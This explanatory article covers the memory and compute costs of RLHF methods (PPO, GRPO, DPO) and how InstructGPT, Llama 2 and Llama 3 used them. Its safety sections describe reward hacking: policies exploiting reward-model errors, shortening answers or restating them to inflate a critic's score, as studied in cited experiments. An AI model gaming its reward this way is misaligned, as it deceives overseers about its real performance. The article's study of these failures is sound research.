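# How compute and memory budgets shape the alignment training methods AI labs use

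## The models held in memory during alignment training

Alignment training changes how a language model behaves, so that it follows instructions, answers truthfully and declines dangerous requests. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text well, but the most likely continuation of a question is often not a good answer to it. A common remedy is preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and a training algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. Early preference training ran four large models together. Since 2023, AI companies have removed these models from the process one by one. Some of the four also limited what the trained model could learn, so removing them affects safety as well as cost.

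Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the sequence of steps at OpenAI, on the modest task of summarising Reddit posts. They began with supervised fine-tuning: a pretrained model learned to imitate summaries that people had written. Next they hired labelers, showed them a post with two summaries, and asked which was better. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. From these they trained a reward model, a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces a single number in place of the next word. Its training loss for one comparison is

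loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

where x is the post, y₁ the summary that the labeler preferred, y₀ the other one, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If y₁ scores 2 points above y₀, the formula reads this as an 88% chance that a person prefers y₁, and the loss is small. If the order is wrong, the loss is large and training pushes the two scores the other way.

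In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) adjusted the model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The resulting model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 61% of their judgements, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

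### What each model does

The policy is the model being trained, and the only one of the four that users will talk to. During reinforcement learning, it generates answers to a batch of prompts, and each answer is called a rollout.

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the supervised model. It computes the probability of each token in every rollout but generates no text itself. Comparing these probabilities with the policy's shows how far the policy has moved.

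The reward model reads a finished answer and returns a score. It is also frozen, and Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that this keeps the objective fixed while the policy changes. For tasks such as mathematics or programming, the reward model can be replaced by a verifier, a program or rule that checks the answer, for instance by running unit tests.

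The critic, or value network, reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward that the finished one will receive. Suppose it predicts 0.7 halfway through an answer that ends up with a reward of 0.9. The difference, +0.2, is the advantage, and PPO makes the tokens that followed more likely. If the prediction had been 0.95, the advantage would have been -0.05, and PPO would have made those tokens less likely. Without this baseline, PPO would make every high-scoring answer to an easy prompt more likely, even the mediocre ones, and the updates would be very noisy. The right prediction depends on how good the policy currently is, so the critic must keep training alongside it.

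PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. It compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the version that wrote the answer, and it removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. This clipping compares the policy only with its own state a few moments earlier, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The reference model serves as the anchor against that drift because it stays fixed.

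### Reward minus β times KL

The policy does not simply maximise the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues gave it this reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the policy's probability rises relative to the reference model's. Averaged over the answers that the policy produces, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets how strongly this logarithm reduces the reward. If the policy is twenty times as likely as the reference model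 to write a certain answer, the logarithm is about 3, and a β of 0.05 lowers the answer's reward by 0.15.

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a set of slides from a course on post-training, shows in a few lines of code how to compute the penalty in practice. The code samples an answer from the policy, runs it through both models, and subtracts one total log-probability from the other. Each total is a sum over tokens, so the penalty can be applied to individual tokens, whereas the reward model's score is usually given only at the end of the answer.

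The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already made the second point, saying that the policy should stay in the range where the reward model is valid. That work set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to raise or lower β by up to 2% at a time to reach it, rather than keeping β fixed.

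How much depends on β becomes clear from the best possible solution to this objective, which has a closed form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The ideal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. With a small β, whether the policy favors the better answer depends almost entirely on whether the reward model scored that one-point difference correctly.

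### The arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter model

A model takes up far more memory during training than when it is frozen, meaning its parameters are not being updated. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into limited memory, counted 16 bytes for each parameter under a common training set-up: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which training should change it), 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. A frozen model needs only the first 2. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still counts this way.

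A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen. The table applies these figures to PPO and two successors. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has no critic and uses the average reward of several answers the policy generates for the same prompt as its baseline. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, with no reward model or critic. The table's figures are for models of equal size and exclude activations (the intermediate results of a pass through the network) and the caches needed for generation.

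| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory | Rollouts in the training loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic | reward model, reference model | 252 GB | yes |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reward model, reference model | 140 GB | yes |
| GRPO with a verifier | policy | reference model | 126 GB | yes |
| GRPO with a verifier, no reference model | policy | none | 112 GB | yes |
| Standard DPO | policy | reference model | 126 GB | no |

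The most demanding method in the table uses 140 GB more than the least demanding. The critic accounts for 112 GB of that difference and the reference model for 14 GB. On GPUs with 80 GB each, PPO would need at least four, while every other method in the table fits on two. Dropping the reference model from GRPO would therefore not reduce the number of GPUs needed in this example.

Labs can reduce even the 14 GB. Besta and colleagues note that engineers can compress frozen models, move them out of GPU memory or run them as a separate service, since training doesn't update them. Because DPO trains on fixed data, a lab can also compute the reference model's outputs once and store them. Labs have fewer ways to save memory on the critic while it is being trained. They can choose a smaller one, but Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, reward model and critic of the same size.

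Measured savings are smaller than the table suggests. Three groups have compared ordinary PPO with a version that keeps the critic but freezes it, which should save 44% or slightly more by the arithmetic above. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) reports 41.4 GB per GPU for standard PPO and 27.5 GB when only the policy is trained, a cut of about a third. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), one frozen model served as both reward model and critic for an 8-billion-parameter policy, and peak memory fell by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 GB. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 29% drop, from 32.4 to 23.0 GB per GPU, with 4-billion-parameter models. Activations and caches probably explain most of the difference between the expected and measured savings, since they occupy memory whether or not the critic trains. The critic is still by far the largest component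 that can be removed.

### Why generation takes so much of the time

Memory determines how many GPUs a training run needs, but not how long the run takes. The critic is often not the largest contributor to that time.

PPO and GRPO learn from answers that the current policy has just generated. Each update changes the policy, so it has to generate new answers. DPO instead uses pairs of answers that were generated once, before training starts. Besta and colleagues point out that DPO therefore cannot explore answers beyond what its dataset covers.

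The analysis separates work, the total number of operations, from depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. A language model generates each token only after the previous one, so an answer of T tokens requires T sequential passes through the network, and extra hardware cannot shorten that chain for a single answer. During scoring and training, the text already exists, so the network can process all its tokens in parallel. PPO and GRPO both include the T-step chain in their training loops, while DPO does not. In this analysis, PPO differs from GRPO only in the critic's forward and backward passes and the memory the critic uses.

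Operation counts alone are misleading. For a model with P parameters and a batch of T tokens, Li and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about 2PT operations and a full training update takes 6PT. By that estimate, the part of a PPO step after generation takes about 20PT when all four models are present. This covers four forward passes (the reward model, the reference model, the critic, and the policy's own probabilities before the update) and two updates. The critic accounts for 8PT and the reference model for 2PT. Generating the answers takes roughly another 2PT, no more than a single forward pass.

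Generating answers nevertheless takes much longer, because the chips spend their time fetching numbers from memory instead of calculating with them. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), a paper on faster generation, explains that the GPU reads every weight matrix from memory at each step to produce one new token per answer, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. The weights of the 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB. A chip that reads 3 terabytes per second needs almost 5 milliseconds to read them once, so a 10,000-token answer takes at least 47 seconds, however fast the chip can multiply. Writing many answers at once lets them share each read, but only until the short answers finish and a few long ones are left.

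*EfficientRollout* (2026) describes a batch from a 7-billion-parameter model in which half of the answers were complete within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the whole batch took about 88 seconds. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) found a more extreme imbalance, with the GPUs spending 46% to 82% of generation time on a single remaining answer.

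Generation's share of the total time varies with the workload. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model in two settings. Generation took 134 of 185 seconds per step in one and 100 of 151 in the other, while the training update took about 31 seconds in both. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for very long answers, over 90%. In the survey's own runs, which had shorter answers, generation's share was 49% and 58%.

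In a PPO run that Li and colleagues timed, with answers capped at 5,120 tokens, generation took only 181 of 582 seconds, or 31%. Updating the critic took another 151 seconds, nearly as long as updating the policy. So the critic can take a lot of time as well as memory, and generation dominates the run time most clearly when there is no critic. GRPO may also add to generation time. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labs often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because comparing those answers replaces the critic.

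Engineers can reduce the time training spends waiting for generation by running both at once on separate machines. Iso and colleagues tried this with 16 nodes, and generation held up training for only 10 seconds of a 75-second step. But 12 of the 16 nodes were used only for generation, so the shorter wait required more hardware. The policy also learned from answers written by a slightly older version of itself.

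### Three safety properties, and why the critic supplies none of them

For safety, the number of models matters less than what they make possible. Three properties are worth distinguishing: an explicit constraint that keeps the policy close to an earlier model, a scorer independent of the policy, and an evaluator not used in training.

The reference model and the KL penalty together help keep the new model's behaviour close to the earlier model's, except where a change raises the reward enough to outweigh the penalty. This is useful if developers have tested the earlier model and know roughly how it behaves. However, a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty at any fixed β, and the penalty carries over the earlier model's faults as well as its strengths. In the 7-billion-parameter example, the reference model requires 14 GB of memory and one forward pass.

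A scorer is independent of the policy if updating the policy doesn't change the scorer. The policy can then raise its score only by changing its answers. A separate frozen reward model and a verifier both meet this condition. An independent scorer may well still share blind spots with the policy if both started from the same model, and Stiennon and colleagues started their reward model and policy from the same supervised model. A policy can also learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, even when it cannot alter the scorer.

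A held-out evaluator is a judge or test whose scores never serve as training reward, and an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues shows why it matters. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varying β to control how hard each one was optimised, and asked human labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more of it, people's preferences fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The reward model's scores alone would have shown steady progress. A held-out evaluator takes up no memory in the training loop, though collecting human judgements is slow and costs money.

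PPO's critic does not fill this last role, even though it is a separate network that assesses the policy's work, because it is trained to predict the reward itself. After each batch, PPO adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the actual rewards, so it learns whatever errors those rewards contain. The 2020 reward model had one such error, a bias towards length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. A critic trained on those scores learns to predict a high reward for a long summary, so when the policy pads its text and receives a high reward, the critic's prediction is correct. Stiennon and colleagues also initialised their critic with the reward model's parameters.

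Lambert's textbook explains that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt and the text so far changes the noise in the update but not its average direction. A critic that supplies this baseline therefore does not determine which behaviour the training favours. Removing the critic can make training less stable or less efficient, but it does not reduce oversight, because the critic provided none.

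Li and colleagues tested a critic that had learned from a verifier to predict whether a mathematical answer would be correct, and was good at it. They froze the critic and used its raw prediction as the only reward. Within 100 steps the policy had shortened its answers by 73%, because the critic tended to score shorter answers higher even among equally correct ones. Accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points over those steps and by 32 points by step 230, while the critic's average score climbed to 0.70 above the true success rate. Correcting the score for length led to a subtler failure. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 21% to 29% and then fell to 16% as the policy began restating its answer dozens of times. The decline showed up on held-out problems, while on the training problems the critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate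 throughout.

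## How InstructGPT and Llama 2 used all four models

OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2-Chat are the two best-documented early assistants trained with PPO. Both teams extended Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation method to general requests and explained most of their design choices. Cost influenced those choices years before labs began removing whole models from PPO training.

### InstructGPT's stages and its KL penalty

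Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. For the reward model, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, which is quicker than judging separate pairs. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from all of them together, so it needed only nine forward passes, one per answer. Grouping the pairs this way also prevented the overfitting that occurred when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset.

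PPO then ran for 256,000 rollouts on about 31,000 customer prompts, in batches of 512. The reference model was the supervised model the policy started from, and the critic began as a copy of the reward model. The KL penalty, with β = 0.02, was meant to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", also called reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues also varied β and asked people to rate the results. Ratings were highest at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor both with no penalty and at β = 2.

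### The added pretraining gradients

PPO made the model worse at some things that GPT-3 could already do. On SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, the 175B model's score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 when the prompt included worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax" and worried about the incentive they create, since a developer might prefer an unaligned model that performs better. Their remedy was to keep some ordinary pretraining going during PPO:

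objective = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

The first term is the penalised reward from the background section. The second term rises as the policy gives a higher probability to z, a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The coefficient γ was 27.8. With this addition, the SQuADv2 score returned to 69.9, but without worked examples it recovered only to 59.9, below GPT-3's 64.3.

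A stronger KL penalty, which also ties the policy to an earlier model, did not work as a substitute for the pretraining gradients. The researchers tried it on the 1.3B model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the losses in ability remained and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers the policy writes during training, and those answers contain little that resembles a reading comprehension test. InstructGPT therefore needed pretraining data to keep its earlier abilities, even though the reference model guarded against reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues added that the pretraining text could also bring back undesirable behaviour that it contains. Lambert counts the pretraining gradients among the many additions that labs made to stabilise one model and dropped in the next.

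### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues reported compute in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175B model took 4.9, and PPO with pretraining gradients mixed in took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining compute.

Much of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to the pretraining gradients. The run used eight pretraining examples for every rollout, or about two million. If each filled the model's context of roughly 2,000 tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 51 petaflop/s-days. That would leave about nine for everything else in PPO, including generating and scoring answers.

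These sums were small for a company that had already trained GPT-3, yet labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

### A small reward model and a small critic

The researchers still economised by pairing every policy, including the 175B one, with a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters each. A 175B reward model could reach a lower error on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. Using a reward model and a critic of that size would also "greatly increase the compute requirements of PPO". In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models led to equally strong policies.

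The byte counts from the background section show how much memory this saved. The last row is a hypothetical run with four models of equal size.

| Policy | Reward model and critic | Total memory | Critic's share | Reference model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 6B each | 131 GB | 73% | 2% |
| 6B | 6B each | 216 GB | 44% | 6% |
| 175B | 6B each | 3,258 GB | 3% | 11% |
| 175B | 175B each | 6,300 GB | 44% | 6% |

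The small components roughly halved the memory for the largest model and, by the estimates in the background section, the computation in each step after generation. The common claim that the critic accounts for nearly half of PPO's memory therefore holds only when the critic is as large as the policy. In OpenAI's 175B run, which needed at least 41 GPUs with 80 GB each, removing the critic would have freed 96 GB, little more than the memory of one GPU. Removing the reference model would have freed 350 GB. A lab could save memory by shrinking the critic without changing the algorithm, as OpenAI had done by 2022.

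Shrinking the reward model raises a separate safety concern, because the policy is trained to maximize the reward model's scores even when they are wrong. OpenAI accepted a reward model 29 times smaller than the policy because it found that the policies trained with it were just as good as those trained with a larger one. As an independent check, human labelers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

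None of the four models could correct the choice of what to reward. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and the order changed only in the final evaluations. When a prompt told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size. The policy had learned to follow instructions, as the reward was meant to teach it, so this was not reward hacking.

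### Llama 2's separate scores for helpfulness and safety

For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta's stated reason was that these goals sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for a single model to score both well. Annotators compared answers under separate guidelines for each goal, and each reward model was trained mainly on the comparisons for its goal.

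Each specialised model was better at its own task. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. When annotators had found one answer significantly better, the safety model agreed 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. The gap was wider on the helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model agreed 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

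Meta did not average the two scores. For each answer y to a prompt x, the rule chose one of them:

R_c(x, y) = R_s(x, y) if x carries a safety tag or R_s(x, y) < 0.15

R_c(x, y) = R_h(x, y) otherwise

R_s and R_h are the safety and helpfulness scores, each between 0 and 1, and the tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness. If its safety score is 0.10, its reward is also 0.10, and making it more helpful doesn't change that. With a safety score of 0.16, the reward is 0.9, and a higher safety score wouldn't increase it.

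The 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the answers below it were unsafe. The tags therefore mattered, because Meta used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky, whatever the score was. Meta also used the safety model outside PPO, to filter extra training answers. It generated these by adding an instruction to be safe and responsible to adversarial prompts, and kept an answer only if the safety model scored it higher than the original answer.

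With two reward models, the PPO stage involved five models. The Llama 2 paper does not give the critic's size in its account of this stage. If all five had 70 billion parameters, they would need 2,660 GB by the same byte count, and the second reward model would account for 140 GB, or about 5%. Running a separate model to score safety therefore added relatively little memory, although collecting the judgements to train it cost extra.

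### Rejection sampling first, then PPO

Meta trained five versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling, in which the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to imitate that answer. This method needs no critic, and generation and training happen in separate phases. After V4, Meta ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced.

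The compute used for rejection sampling also helped train the smaller Llama 2 models. Meta ran rejection sampling only with the 70B model, then trained the smaller models on the selected answers.

Llama 2 had a problem with forgetting, much like InstructGPT's. Its third version learned only from answers that the second had written, and it became worse at composing rhyming poems. Like OpenAI, Meta used data to restore the lost ability, adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set.

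Meta set the KL penalty coefficient β during PPO to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. Before applying the penalty, the researchers converted the reward scores back from the 0-to-1 range and standardised them, to make training more stable and balance the scores against the penalty. These coefficients cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.02, because the rewards were on different scales.

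The penalty coefficients (β) were still very small. By the closed-form solution in the background section, a one-point difference in reward at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 5 × 10²¹, compared with the reference model. At β = 0.005 the factor exceeds 10⁸⁶, and after Meta's rescaling one point was only about one standard deviation. A policy trained to that optimum would have kept little of the reference model's behaviour wherever rewards differed, but both labs stopped training far earlier. InstructGPT's run lasted about 500 batches and Llama 2's between 200 and 400, and Meta used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The short runs probably did as much as the penalty to keep the policies close to where they began.

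### What Meta did about reward hacking

Touvron and colleagues used the KL penalty to stabilize training and reduce reward hacking. They had used public preference datasets to help start the reward models before Meta had enough comparisons of its own, and they kept those datasets in the training mixture because the variety might also make reward hacking harder. They did not test that idea separately.

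The most laborious measure was collecting new human judgements throughout training. Annotators delivered more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the policy improved, it wrote answers unlike those the reward models had seen, and the reward models' accuracy could fall quickly. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training. A KL penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable, whereas fresh comparisons move that region along with the policy. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter analysis of the release, judged this control over the data very hard to reproduce.

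Meta also checked directly for reward hacking by scoring its models with an additional, more general reward model trained on public datasets, and found no divergence from the main ones. This held-out evaluator was imperfect because the main reward models had also trained partly on public data. Meta used OpenAI's GPT-4 as another judge, and it favored Llama 2-Chat over ChatGPT in more than 60% of cases, a smaller margin than Meta's own reward models gave. Human raters, who judged a different set of about 4,000 prompts, favored Llama 2-Chat by even less. They preferred the 70B model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called 31.5% a tie.

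To save money and work faster, Meta used the latest reward models' scores to choose among candidate Llama 2 models within each round, and reserved human evaluation for major versions. Most decisions between versions therefore depended on the same kind of score that the models had been trained to increase.

### Instability and engineering work

Each PPO iteration on the 70B model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations lasted between 18 and 37 hours. To reach that speed, Meta had to fix a slowdown in generation. It had split the model's weights across many GPUs with a method called FSDP, which assembles each layer when a computation needs it. This works well for scoring and training, but it made generation roughly 20 times slower because generation needs a separate pass for every token. The engineers fixed this by gathering a full copy of the weights on each machine before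 generation and deleting it afterwards. The slowdown came only from the policy, so a smaller critic would not have prevented it.

Touvron and colleagues recalled that many of them had preferred supervised training at the start of the project because reinforcement learning was "known for its instability". They later called reinforcement learning highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". They were comparing PPO with paying people to write more and better answers, which looked more expensive and couldn't train a model to write better than its best annotators. For the next generation, Llama 3, Meta compared PPO with DPO and chose DPO.

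## How Llama 3 moved from PPO to DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human preferences with two models in memory, while PPO needs four. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) because PPO was complex and compute-intensive, requiring them to train several language models and generate text inside the training loop. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering in dialogue. Fourteen months later, Meta reported using it on a model of 405 billion parameters.

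### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the objective that PPO maximises. For a prompt x, it is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the average E runs over the answers y that the policy π writes. The background section gave the best possible policy up to a constant. Written in full, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* shows why this policy is the best one:

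J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so every other policy scores lower.

Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of just ten tokens. PPO gets around this by improving the policy gradually from sampled answers. Rafailov and colleagues instead took the logarithm of the formula for π* and solved it for the reward:

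r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Like reward-model training, the derivation next assumes that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. The probability then depends only on π* and the reference model.

Finally, DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π* and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

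loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

This is the reward-model loss from the background section, with β · log( π/π_ref ) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. Computing it requires only the probabilities of existing answers, so the training loop needs no reward model, critic or rollouts.

### One preference pair in numbers

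Suppose a user asks how to treat a wasp sting, and a labeler prefers a short, accurate answer to a rambling one. The reference model gives the short answer a log-probability of −40 and the rambling one −38, so it is about seven times as likely to write the worse answer. With β = 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, the loss takes these values:

| State of the policy | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Loss |
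|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −38 | 0.69 |
| Later, outcome A | −37 | −45 | 0.31 |
| Later, outcome B | −45 | −55 | 0.26 |

At the start the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the formula gives the labeler's choice a probability of 50%. In outcome A, the preferred answer's log-ratio has risen by 3 and the rejected one's has fallen by 7. Multiplying the difference of 10 by β gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. DPO weights each pair by how far the implicit reward is from ranking it correctly, so this pair's weight in the next update falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of the method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

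Outcome B has the lowest loss in the table, although the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer than at the start. The rejected answer's probability fell by an even larger factor, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, which turned out to matter for safety training.

### Meta's reasons

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's researchers tried PPO as well, but that DPO used less computing power on large models and gave better results, most clearly on tests such as IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys verifiable instructions like a minimum word count. They also named managing complexity as one of the project's three priorities, and so preferred a fairly simple procedure to reinforcement learning algorithms, which they considered less stable and harder to scale. They gave no figures for the comparison and did not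 cite safety as a reason.

As a rough estimate from the byte counts in the background section, PPO with four models of 405 billion parameters would need 14,580 GB of memory, or at least 183 GPUs with 80 GB each. DPO would need half as much. But Meta could have kept PPO and used a reward model and critic of 6 billion parameters each, the sizes OpenAI chose for InstructGPT. PPO would then need 7,398 GB, only 108 GB more than DPO. Memory alone is therefore a weak argument against PPO at this scale, unless a small reward model and critic would have been too inaccurate.

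Generating responses during training was probably the larger burden. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that this step took more than 95% of PPO's training time in experiments at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

### What stayed in Llama 3's training

Meta still generated many answers for Llama 3, but between training phases, and it kept the reward model. In each of six rounds, annotators compared answers from the latest models, and Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. As with Llama 2, Meta then used the reward model for rejection sampling, typically with 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. It then trained the model with DPO, whereas Llama 2's final version had used PPO at this stage.

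Generating outside the loop let Meta use software built for fast text generation, which more than doubled the throughput of rejection sampling. Meta also used the reward model to filter the fine-tuning data. It had earlier Llama 3 models rate the same examples, and their ratings often disagreed with the reward model's. Meta found more of the good examples by keeping those that either scorer rated highly than by using one scorer alone.

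For DPO, Meta mainly used the most recent comparisons, so that the answers resembled what the current policy would write. It used only pairs in which annotators had rated one answer "better" or "significantly better" than the other. Meta also changed the loss in two ways.

The first change was to exclude formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, from the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO pushes the probability of the same token up and down at once. Meta suspected that this conflict was causing the model to repeat itself or stop abruptly. The second change was to add a term, weighted at 0.2, that rewards the policy for giving the preferred answer a high probability, partly to prevent the decline seen in outcome B.

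DPO was also a short stage. Meta trained it only on short texts and found that this did not harm Llama 3's ability to handle long ones. The researchers attributed this to DPO taking fewer steps than supervised fine-tuning. As with InstructGPT and Llama 2, the short run probably helped keep the policy near its starting point.

### PPO on eight GPUs

Teams with less hardware had a more immediate reason to avoid PPO. For *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) at Amazon worked with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on eight GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. Their PPO set-up loaded the policy, the initial model and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. To fit these in memory, they had to compress the policy and the reward model to 8 bits per parameter, even though they were training only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA). They considered PPO infeasible for a model of this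 size on one or two moderate GPUs.

Their alternative resembles Llama 3's process on a small scale. The supervised model generated 16 answers to each prompt, the reward model scored each one, and every pair of answers with a large enough score gap became training data for DPO. Scoring finished before DPO training began, so the reward model never had to share memory with the policy being trained.

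On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, the best version of this method scored 5.51, DPO on the original human-labelled pairs scored 5.26, and PPO scored 5.22. The limited hardware may have affected this comparison, since PPO had to use compressed models. Khaki and colleagues trained only for helpfulness and cautioned that the results might not apply to harmlessness.

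### Answers missing from the dataset

DPO keeps the reference model but compares the policy with it only on the answers in its dataset, whereas PPO's KL penalty applies to whatever the policy is currently generating, including unfamiliar behaviour. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes DPO's KL constraint as implicit. DPO's derivation guarantees the same optimum as PPO only if the implicit reward is correct for all answers, which a finite set of preference pairs cannot ensure.

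Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave a small example of what can go wrong. There are three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for these two answers, the DPO loss is

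loss = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever b = 0 and a is above zero, so a policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises it. PPO could never produce that policy, because its optimum multiplies each answer's reward factor by its reference probability, which is zero for the third answer. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that every policy PPO can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't produce every policy that does.

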